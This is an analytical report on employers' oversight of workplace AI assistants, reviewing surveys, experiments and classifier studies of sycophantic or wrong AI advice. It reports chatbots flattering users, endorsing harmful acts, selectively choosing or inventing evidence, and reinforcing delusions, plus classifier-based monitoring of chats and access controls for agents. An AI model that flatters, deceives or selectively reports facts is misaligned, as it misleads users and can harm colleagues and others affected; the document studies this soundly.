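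Leaks can be catastrophic, as the Binance theft showed, but that is a better argument for limiting what an AI tool can access than for scanning prompts. Some bad advice also causes sudden, irreversible harm, as when a supervisor is injured reaching into a running conveyor belt.

The claim that people can reject bad advice is also partly true. Marta's paste became a leak as soon as she submitted it, but the accusation did no harm to her colleagues until she sent the email. Before then, she could have changed her mind or asked a friend. A payroll clerk who is given the wrong filing date may well look it up if they half remember a different one. The chance to reject advice protects less against harmful reinforcement, because the user already agrees with what the AI says. Experiments can measure how often people reject bad advice.

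This safeguard also disappears when software acts on its own conclusions. An AI agent that files the tax return itself gives the clerk no chance to notice the wrong date. If employers have neglected controls on advice because people can intervene, they should check output more carefully as they hand more work to agents.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model gives some support to the argument about employees' judgement, because it implies that an employer should allow people more freedom when their pay depends more on results. A manager whose bonus depends on the new warehouse has reason to question flattering advice about it, and the company has less reason to interfere. The argument is weaker for Marta, because her accusation could harm two colleagues who had no say in whether she trusted the assistant.

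An employer that doesn't read employees' chats, out of respect for their judgement, can still test the assistant by asking it invented questions and grading the answers. Such tests are less likely than reading chats to catch harmful reinforcement, so they only partly avoid the conflict between respecting employees' judgement and checking for harmful advice. It's also doubtful that respect for employees explains what companies buy, given that Microsoft sells them software to look for emotional outbursts in employees' messages.

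### What happens in firms that sell advice

These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ on what should lead an employer to check advice more.

| Explanation | Change that should lead to more checks on advice |
|---|---|
| Competing tasks | Credit for checking advice, or a separate team to do it |
| Advice as a credence good | A reliable way to judge answers, such as a contract to compare them with |
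| Missing ownership | One person who answers for bad advice and has a budget to prevent it |
| Rational priority | Larger losses from advice, or fewer chances for a person to reject it |

Investment advisers offer a partial test of these theories. They sell advice, so bad advice can lose them clients and get them into trouble with a regulator. Goodwin's *2026 SEC Exam Priorities for Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), a law firm's briefing, told them to be ready to show examiners how they monitor AI output for accuracy. If ownership and the size of the possible loss matter most, advisers are likely to control output about as carefully as the use of AI tools. If the main obstacle is that advice is hard to judge, their checks on output are still likely to be weaker.

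Checks on AI output lagged behind acceptable-use policies and tool inventories in the Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026), which covered compliance staff at 411 firms in April and May 2026. 86% of firms had a policy on acceptable use of AI, and 86% kept an inventory of their AI tools. Only 48% had a formal policy or procedure for human oversight of AI output, and 37% had policies and procedures for testing and validating it. Firms that didn't use AI explain little of the gap. Even if all the firms with testing procedures were among the 80% that had adopted AI tools, only about 46% of adopters would have such procedures.

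This result fits the measurement theories better than a simple theory of ownership, but it doesn't rule out rational priority. *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 70% of surveyed firms limited AI to internal uses, such as summarising research, while 10% allowed uses that involved clients directly. So at most firms, AI output still reaches clients only through a human adviser. Holmstrom and Milgrom would also expect this kind of restriction where an employer finds performance hard to measure. The 10% would be a better test of rational priority, which implies that those firms should test output much more often than the rest.

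The lag in output testing could also be temporary. A firm can write a policy in a week, but testing answers requires finding experts and deciding what counts as correct. The share of firms with acceptable use policies rose to 86% from about 64% in a comparable survey in autumn 2025, and 72% said they had increased their compliance testing around AI. But comparison with the previous year's survey gives no clear sign that output testing is catching up. According to InvestmentNews' *AI tops compliance concerns for RIAs, survey finds*, nearly half of firms with AI tools had no formal testing of their output, implying that slightly more than half did. The questions may have differed, and many firms in the 2026 survey were new to AI, so the two results don't show a decline. If output testing becomes as common as written policies within a few years, that will suggest that the difficulty of measurement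 only delayed it.

Some firms already test AI answers thoroughly. OpenAI's *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services* describes how the bank tests each use of AI before introducing it. Financial advisers and prompt engineers graded the AI's summaries for accuracy and coherence, and the bank tested its internal assistant daily with sample questions to find weaknesses. The article is an advertisement by OpenAI, which sells the underlying model. However, Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's work on generative AI, has also discussed the method in an interview, which Mishra (2025) introduces in *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works*.

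Morgan Stanley's example shows that an employer with enough at stake can find ways to measure some advice. Its best-documented checks mostly cover the parts that are easiest to grade, where a grader can compare the answer with a source, such as summarising a research report or finding information in a collection of 100,000 documents. Those tests wouldn't necessarily reveal whether the assistant encourages an adviser who has become too attached to one share.

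The regulator FINRA's 2026 guidance, *GenAI*, suggests that brokerage firms consider broader checks, including testing AI for accuracy, monitoring prompts and answers, and having people regularly look for errors or bias. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply when firms use AI.

FINRA's next annual report put more weight on access in its suggestions for AI agents. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists narrow system access, no access to trading or payment systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. FINRA also warned that agents can compound hallucinated errors, so it was worried about bad output as well as leaks.

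Access control is also a way to limit the damage from bad advice without having to judge the advice. If an agent wrongly concludes that a client should sell everything, it can't act on that conclusion without access to the trading system. This restricts only the agent's own actions, so a human adviser who finds the recommendation convincing can still place the trade.

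## Experiments on how agreeable or wrong AI advice affects people

An employer that doesn't check AI advice relies on its staff to catch bad answers. In experiments, people often miss these answers, especially when nobody tells them the right answer afterwards. But AI advice also improves some decisions, even when it flatters the person asking.

### Flattery after a quarrel

The experiments closest to Marta's chat are about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 11,587 prompts. They measured how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

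Of these prompts, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models' answers still supported the poster in 51% of cases on average. Another 6,560 prompts described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, and the models' answers endorsed the act in 47% of these cases.

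In the best-known result, the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. The 49% is probably a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. According to Stanford University (2026), it covers the Reddit posts and a set of general advice questions, and a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate there was zero. The rates for the advice questions and the harmful acts leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. The typical model took a side on only about 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

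The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having written a Reddit post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. On seven-point scales, everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. The table gives the average rating after flattery minus the average after criticism.

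| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Half of the flattered participants apologised or admitted fault in their letters to the other person, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. One reason may be that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often. Marta's assistant likewise offered no innocent explanation for the silence in the kitchen.

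Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI thought less of it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that flattery affects even users who recognise it.

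A serious limitation of these experiments is that they had no group without AI. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* explains that the comparison model was instructed to be critical but polite. The difference between the groups could therefore mean that flattery made people more stubborn, that criticism made them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

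Also, no one established who was right in the real conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. If a participant was right, becoming surer of it did no harm. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of error, since the Reddit forum had already judged the poster to be wrong, but participants had no relationship at stake in them.

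### Flattering advice compared with no advice

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 American participants to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, dividing money between savings and a fund, or choosing how much to produce when demand is uncertain. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either immediately, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with an AI instructed to be more flattering.

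If flattery entrenches people in their views, those who lean in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to an AI. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the gap would widen.

With the ordinary AI, the gap between people's views narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, and accuracy on tasks with a correct answer improved by 0.12 standard deviations. These effects are modest, but most experts had feared the opposite. The AI did flatter people, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's side, but the other 38% gave users reasons to think again. Extra flattery reduced the narrowing but didn't push people further apart than they would have been without AI.

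Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it. People who used AI less than once a week moved together less, which fits this explanation.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but they compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. People may enjoy agreement up to a point and then find it annoying.

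This is the strongest evidence against assuming that an agreeable assistant makes decisions worse. But people can easily give up a preference about a savings account that they stated a minute ago. A manager who has spent weeks arguing for a second warehouse may use the same 62% of supporting points to fill a memo and ignore the rest.

### Forecasts and diagnoses

McGlauflin (2023) reported on research by the consultancy BCG, which found that people who used ChatGPT on a business problem did worse, and that those who had first received half an hour of training in it declined the most. They had become overconfident. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but later experiments have also found overconfidence.

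*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives looked at recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and predicted the price a month later. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and the other half talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. This is weak evidence because it covers one share over one month, and the optimistic forecasts would have looked better if Nvidia's price had soared.

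In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups made forecasts with AI agents in the discussion. These groups were significantly more accurate than Las Vegas betting odds implied, but their advantage over groups without AI was borderline significant (p = 0.050).

Medicine has the most detailed evidence on wrong AI advice, because researchers can plant errors in cases with a known diagnosis. Researchers call the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, doctors trained in using AI received either error-free or flawed advice, which they could ignore. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points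 lower.

Experience gives people some protection against wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
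|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. They had learned to trust the system from ten correct suggestions at the start, and a month of good results from Copilot might have the same effect.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold. Incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

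Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to a language model improved doctors' reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial found a modest improvement from AI help.

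Whether an assistant helps overall therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong. Suppose a payroll clerk answers 70% of questions correctly by herself, 90% when the assistant is right and 30% when it is wrong. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, she gets 84% right and the employer is better off. If it is wrong 40% of the time, she gets 66% right and would do better without it. The break-even point is an error rate of one in three. Even when the assistant raises her average, it lowers her accuracy from 70% to 30% on the questions it gets wrong.

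Doctors may behave differently in a real clinic than in a test. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the AI. The comparison doesn't show what those doctors would have done with a wrong answer.

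### Finding out that the assistant was wrong

People can learn to distrust a bad AI adviser if they find out the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants, some of which were always right and some always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each chat, they followed the reliable assistants 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistants 38% of the time and the unreliable ones 48% of the time, a difference that was not significant.

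Feedback did not fully protect students. In the first experiment, some saw the assistant argue for the wrong answer four times in a row, yet 61% switched to its answer on a fifth question they had been unsure about. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The assistant was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie, so an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake may be easier to resist.

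Merely offering people an answer can also stop them from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI nearly always got them wrong. In one of their five experiments, participants without AI answered 28% correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%.

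Financial incentives helped a little. When participants with AI gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted it less and got 17% right, about half the 33% achieved by people with the same incentive and no AI. A manager whose bonus depends on the new warehouse may also question the assistant more, but probably not enough.

It was reasonable for participants in this experiment to trust the AI. Most had presumably found AI useful before, and they had no warning that it would do badly on these questions. An employee faces the same problem when an assistant that writes good letters turns out to be poor at employment law.

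Much workplace advice comes without such feedback because it is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after use. An employer that tests its AI assistant could provide some feedback by telling staff where the assistant fails.

### A perfectly rational user can still be misled

People in these experiments may have gone wrong because they were careless. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) removes that explanation by simulating a user who reasons perfectly. This user is Bayesian, so each piece of evidence changes his confidence by exactly as much as it should, given what he assumes about its source.

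Suppose the user is the manager who wants a second warehouse, and demand will not double. He starts undecided, at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The manager gives an opinion. If he is 70% confident that demand will double, there is a 70% chance that he says so.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, such as a sales report and a customer survey. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
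3. The chatbot tells him about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A flattering one picks whatever best supports the opinion he has just given, and invents something if neither piece does.
4. The manager updates his belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, in the direction it points. If the manager hears twelve more reports for doubling than against it, the odds reach 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and he is more than 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of flattery and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds.

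A manager almost never became certain of a false opinion when the chatbot was impartial, but did so in half the conversations when it flattered him in every reply. A chatbot that always flatters provides no real evidence, so the manager becomes certain of whichever opinion he favoured early on. Flattery in even a tenth of replies raised the risk significantly. A chatbot that made false claims at random did less damage, because its errors didn't depend on his opinion.

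Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still select which facts to report, and every such reply would pass a groundedness check. When the manager says that demand will double, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports him 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), whereas a randomly chosen piece would support him only 40% of the time. If every reply flatters him in this way, once he is more than about 71% confident, the next one is more likely to strengthen his mistake than to correct it.

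Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter him but not how often it does. He has to use the same replies to judge both whether demand will double and how far to trust the chatbot. If it agrees with him several times in a row, it may be flattering him, or he may be right.

Once the chatbot flattered in about 60% of replies or more, the informed user became less likely to end up certain of a falsehood, because he noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. With less flattery, many replies contained real information, so he would have been wrong to ignore them all. In a few of these conversations, misleading evidence and flattery together convinced him before he could tell what was happening. Selectively chosen facts fooled him more often than invented ones, probably because the pattern was harder to notice.

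Knowing that a chatbot may flatter still helps a great deal. A user who reasons correctly from accurate assumptions and starts at even odds will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of flattery he considers possible. Real people reason less well, but a real manager can check the sales figures himself, whereas the simulated user gets all his evidence from the chatbot.

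### What users notice, and what they do about it

Many users don't notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs with the help of two chatbots, one that agreed with the students' misconceptions and one that corrected them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the agreeable one. Yet 71% noticed no difference between the two, and the students rated both equally helpful and reliable.

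The sample was small and results varied widely between students, but the difference was statistically significant. The task is also closer to office work than a quarrel is, because whether a program has improved is a matter of fact.

Some people do notice when a chatbot flatters them. Noshin and colleagues studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Many users recognised the flattery from stock praise, such as calling every question excellent. One start-up founder tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Another user learned about the flattery only after becoming convinced that a project would succeed, and then lost all motivation to continue.

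Users who noticed the flattery responded in several ways. About 8% of the discussions, by a rough keyword count, concerned custom instructions that told the chatbot to be more critical. Some users skipped the compliments and read on, which saves time but doesn't make the content less one-sided. Others stopped using chatbots for personal matters or switched to a rival product. At work, switching may solve the flattery problem but lead employees to use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, known as shadow AI.

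Another tactic was to ask neutral questions that didn't hint at the answer the user wanted. Bo and colleagues found some evidence that this works. When students in their pilot sessions asked what was wrong with a program, the agreeable chatbot and the corrective one behaved alike, because the students hadn't given an opinion to agree with. The manager could ask for the case for and against a second warehouse without revealing that he wants one.

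People sometimes suspect a chatbot of flattery too late for the suspicion to help. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for everyday office tasks. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe. Torres and Allan Brooks, the recruiter with the encryption formula, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, but kept spiralling.

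### Short chats and retired models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short sessions. Chats lasted about three minutes in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and just over a minute in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. Harmful reinforcement at work can take weeks. Over that time, flattery could build up, as it does in the simulation, or employees could learn their assistant's habits and discount them, as regular AI users seem to.

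The participants were mostly students or people taking part in online studies, and few had anything important to lose. An employee who must defend a decision to her manager may check the AI's advice more carefully, but she may also be busier and under pressure from her employer to use the tool.

The models have also changed. OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4.5 model that Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues found that newer models often answered their film questions correctly, although all of them failed the hardest question. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but people may check their answers less and so miss more of the remaining mistakes.

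In many of these experiments, the researchers made the advice bad on purpose, by planting errors or telling a chatbot to flatter. The results show how people respond to bad advice. To estimate the harm in its offices, an employer would also have to know how often its assistant gives such advice.

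## What classifiers have found in real conversations

Providers are best placed to find out how often assistants give bad advice in ordinary use, because they hold the chats and can run classifiers over millions of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures, but these come from consumer products and mostly count warning signs rather than cases of harm.

### Rating 1.5 million Claude chats

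Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer chats with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for chats that could distort the user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or take over actions that ought to reflect the user's own values. Marta's chat has elements of the first and third problems, since the assistant told her what her colleagues were up to and then wrote the accusation for her.

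The analysis had four stages. First, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened every chat and discarded those with nothing relevant, such as purely technical tasks, and those in which the user meant to do harm. That left 110,233 chats, about 7% of the sample.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger and more expensive model, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in each remaining chat as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability and a habit of treating the AI as an authority. If a chat showed moderate or severe potential for distortion, Opus checked for signs that the user had actually been misled or had acted on it.

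In the third stage, Opus wrote short summaries of how the AI and the user had behaved. In the fourth, software grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group. The researchers could then study common patterns without reading the chats.

The rating instructions treat a confident claim about what another person is thinking as a potential distortion, so the classifier doesn't have to determine whether Marta's colleagues were plotting. The instructions also class workplace decisions as medium-stakes, so a single exchange like hers would probably be rated mild or moderate.

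But the instructions exclude a good deal of harmful advice. Wrong calculations, faulty code and bad advice on subjective matters such as career choices don't count as reality distortion. If an assistant miscalculated an employee's tax, the study wouldn't record it, however much it cost the employee.

### Why "within one level" is a lenient test

The researchers compared Opus's ratings with 350 ratings by one person, who scored 50 chats on seven scales. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the person's.

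Agreement within one level is an easy test to pass on a four-level scale. A program that ignored the chats and always answered "mild" would pass whenever the person chose none, mild or moderate. If the person used all four levels equally often, the program would score 75%.

Opus did much better than that, but it matched the human's rating exactly in about 260 of 350 cases (74%). Another 77 ratings were one level off, and 13 were further off. The older, simpler method of counting only exact matches would have slightly favoured Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it made more large errors.

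Being one level off matters a lot when the top level is rare. Suppose 100,000 chats include 50 severe ones and 1,000 moderate ones. If a classifier finds all the severe chats but also rates 5% of the moderate ones as severe, it reports 100 severe chats, twice the true number, even though each mistake is off by only one level.

Errors in the other direction would make the reported rate too low, and the validation is too small to show which kind is more common. The researchers publish narrow margins of error for their rates, but these allow only for chance in sampling. They say the study shouldn't be read as giving high-precision estimates.

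There was also only one human rater, so it's unclear how often a second person would have agreed. Some disagreement is likely. When OpenAI asked clinicians for a yes-or-no judgment on whether ChatGPT's replies on mental health were desirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

The screening stage kept almost 90% of the chats that showed moderate or severe distortion potential or a similar level of one of the four risk factors. The researchers measured this by running both models on 5,000 chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Opus rather than a person decided which of those chats were relevant, so the test couldn't reveal any kind of problem that both models overlooked.

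The researchers found some mistakes only when they examined the clusters. One scale was meant to find users who treated the AI as their master, but it also picked up users who made the AI call *them* master, which the percentages alone would not have shown.

### Rare overall, much less rare in some subjects

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of chats, or about one in 1,300, making it the most common of the three kinds at the severe level. The other two each appeared at a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 chats. Severe vulnerability was more common than any of these, at about one chat in 300.

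The rates varied widely by subject when the researchers included moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion. They found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of chats on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all chats, which lowered the overall average.

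The 8% and 0.076% figures measure different things. The 8% applies only to relationship chats and counts both moderate and severe cases of all three kinds of distortion, so it doesn't mean that 8% of those chats confirmed a delusion. Many of the moderate cases may have involved someone who kept asking the AI what to do about a partner.

The low rate for software is also partly due to the method, because the screening removed purely technical chats and the instructions did not cover faulty code. The rate is good evidence that programmers seldom ask Claude to judge their friends, but it doesn't establish that Claude's programming advice is sound.

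Chats that distorted reality tended to get worse as they went on. In most of the clusters, the user looked for confirmation, the AI gave it, and the user built further beliefs on the answer. Chats about moral judgements changed less, with users repeatedly asking for verdicts on much the same situation. A reviewer who reads only the first few messages could therefore get a fair impression of a chat about a selfish flatmate but miss the worst part of one about a supposed conspiracy.

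### Potential harm and actual harm

The ratings measure the potential for harm because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential with that of a visit to the doctor, who controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control could lead to harm, but most patients are presumably better off for having gone.

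The researchers looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of chats, or roughly 720 in the sample, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, or about 270, the user seemed to have taken an action that didn't fit their own values. The two groups may overlap.

Users who had adopted false beliefs cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. This harm is harder to count because a person who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain about the advice.

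The researchers checked these figures less than the others because the cases were so rare that they had only a handful of known examples for refining the classifier. They also analysed each chat separately, so they couldn't see whether someone came back later in a new chat and reported what had happened.

### Users liked the chats with worse ratings

In a separate set of more than 500,000 chats with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief also gave above-average ratings. Approval fell well below average only when users had acted and regretted it.

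This finding fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering replies, but it is weaker evidence. People who rate chats may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical answer. The analysis also applied each rating to the whole conversation, so a high rating might reflect something useful elsewhere in the chat.

The pattern could still matter for how providers train their models. Providers steer training with preference models, which predict which of several replies people would like best. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. Choosing the preferred replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. This preference model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well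 as helpfulness, so one might have expected it to reduce that share.

Distortion potential rose in the same rated chats between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the rise took several months, and users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer simple mistakes, leading fewer people to leave ratings about them and making personal chats a larger share of the rated chats.

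### Nineteen people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It covers 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Their logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

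The paper's introduction puts the share above 80%. The lower figure is averaged across participants, so one person with tens of thousands of messages doesn't dominate it, which may explain the difference.

The definition of sycophancy was broad enough to include messages in which the chatbot just summarised what the user had said to show that it understood. These made up 36% of all chatbot messages. An office assistant that began each answer by restating the request might also score highly. The 37.5% of messages in which the chatbot attached grand significance to the user or the conversation were plainly worse. In one, the chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

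How the researchers chose their sample limits what can be concluded from the 70% figure. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had appeared in news stories. Allan Brooks, the recruiter with the encryption formula, helped connect the researchers with participants. The researchers then excluded logs with no evidence of delusions.

The result therefore describes how chatbots behaved in cases that had already gone wrong. An employer would want to know how likely a case is to go wrong when a chatbot behaves this way. If a million people had received equally flattering messages and only these 19 had become deluded, the study would still have found the same 70%. Without ordinary users' chats coded in the same way for comparison, we can't tell whether 70% is unusual.

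Moore and colleagues say their categories describe what happened to the participants and can't be used to tell delusional chats from ordinary ones. Their classifier, a version of Google's Gemini, agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of a test set. Two researchers read every message it had flagged for violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts, and 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts.

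The study is more useful as a description of how flattery works over a long period. Nine of the 19 logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbot typically rephrased the user's idea, extended it a little and then called it unique and important. Such messages tended to come before longer conversations, although the researchers can't tell whether the praise kept people talking or enthusiastic people attracted more praise. A manager planning a second warehouse could get the same flattery without showing any sign of mental illness.

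### OpenAI's weekly figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

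In the middle row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row.

The share of users is larger than the share of messages because one message is enough to count a person. If someone sends 100 messages in a week and one shows signs of mania, that person is counted, but only 1% of their messages are. Neither column is directly comparable with the rates for Claude, which are shares of whole chats.

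The figures also measure something different. OpenAI's rate includes chats with suicidal users whether the AI's answer was excellent or terrible. Sharma and colleagues mainly rated what the AI and the user did together.

OpenAI examined the answers separately and estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of replies that fell short of its own standards by 65 to 80%, depending on the subject. It gave no starting rate for ordinary use, so readers can't work out how many of these replies remained. On mental health conversations that OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail on them, its automated test scored the new version as 92% compliant and the previous one as 27%.

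OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its results considerably, and that its system can't catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations without some false alarms.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) contains no new rates. It describes new tests that simulate long conversations and reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the earlier rate for psychosis or mania still applied, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of either. Some of them presumably use an assistant at work.

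### The missing figures for work

A comparable rate for enterprise chats is hard to find and may not exist. Sharma and colleagues used only consumer chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes an earlier study of about 4.5 million chats, all from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.

That study also excluded chats that were mainly for producing content, including work documents and business analysis. That exclusion made sense for research on emotional support, but it would probably have removed the manager's memo to the board.

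WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, may be the closest thing to public evidence of how people use AI at work. Its conversations range from casual questions to long professional tasks. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on 100,000 of the English-language ones. But the conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and don't come from any employer's records.

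Contracts with employers may keep business chats out of providers' research, which could explain why two Anthropic studies used consumer data. Another possible reason is that consumer chats are the obvious place to look for people seeking emotional support. An employer could ask its provider whether their contract allows research on its employees' chats and whether anyone has done it.

### Which work chats resemble the risky ones

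Some consumer conversations are about work. Besides the supposed workplace conspiracies, Sharma and colleagues describe a severe cluster in which the AI morally judged workplace conflicts. Careers were the second most common subject, after personal relationships, in chats where users handed their decisions or actions to Claude.

A chat's subject probably predicts its risk better than the type of account does. Marta, for example, asked her employer's assistant about a personal relationship. The table matches some work chats with the closest consumer subject. These matches are judgement calls, and the rates may well differ at work.

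| Chat at work | Closest consumer subject | Moderate or severe potential among consumers |
|---|---|---|
| A quarrel with a colleague, a grievance or a painful appraisal | Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Burnout, sick leave or a return to work after illness | Health and wellness | About 5% |
| Debugging a program | Software development | Under 1% |
| A sales forecast or a plan to expand | No close match | Unknown |

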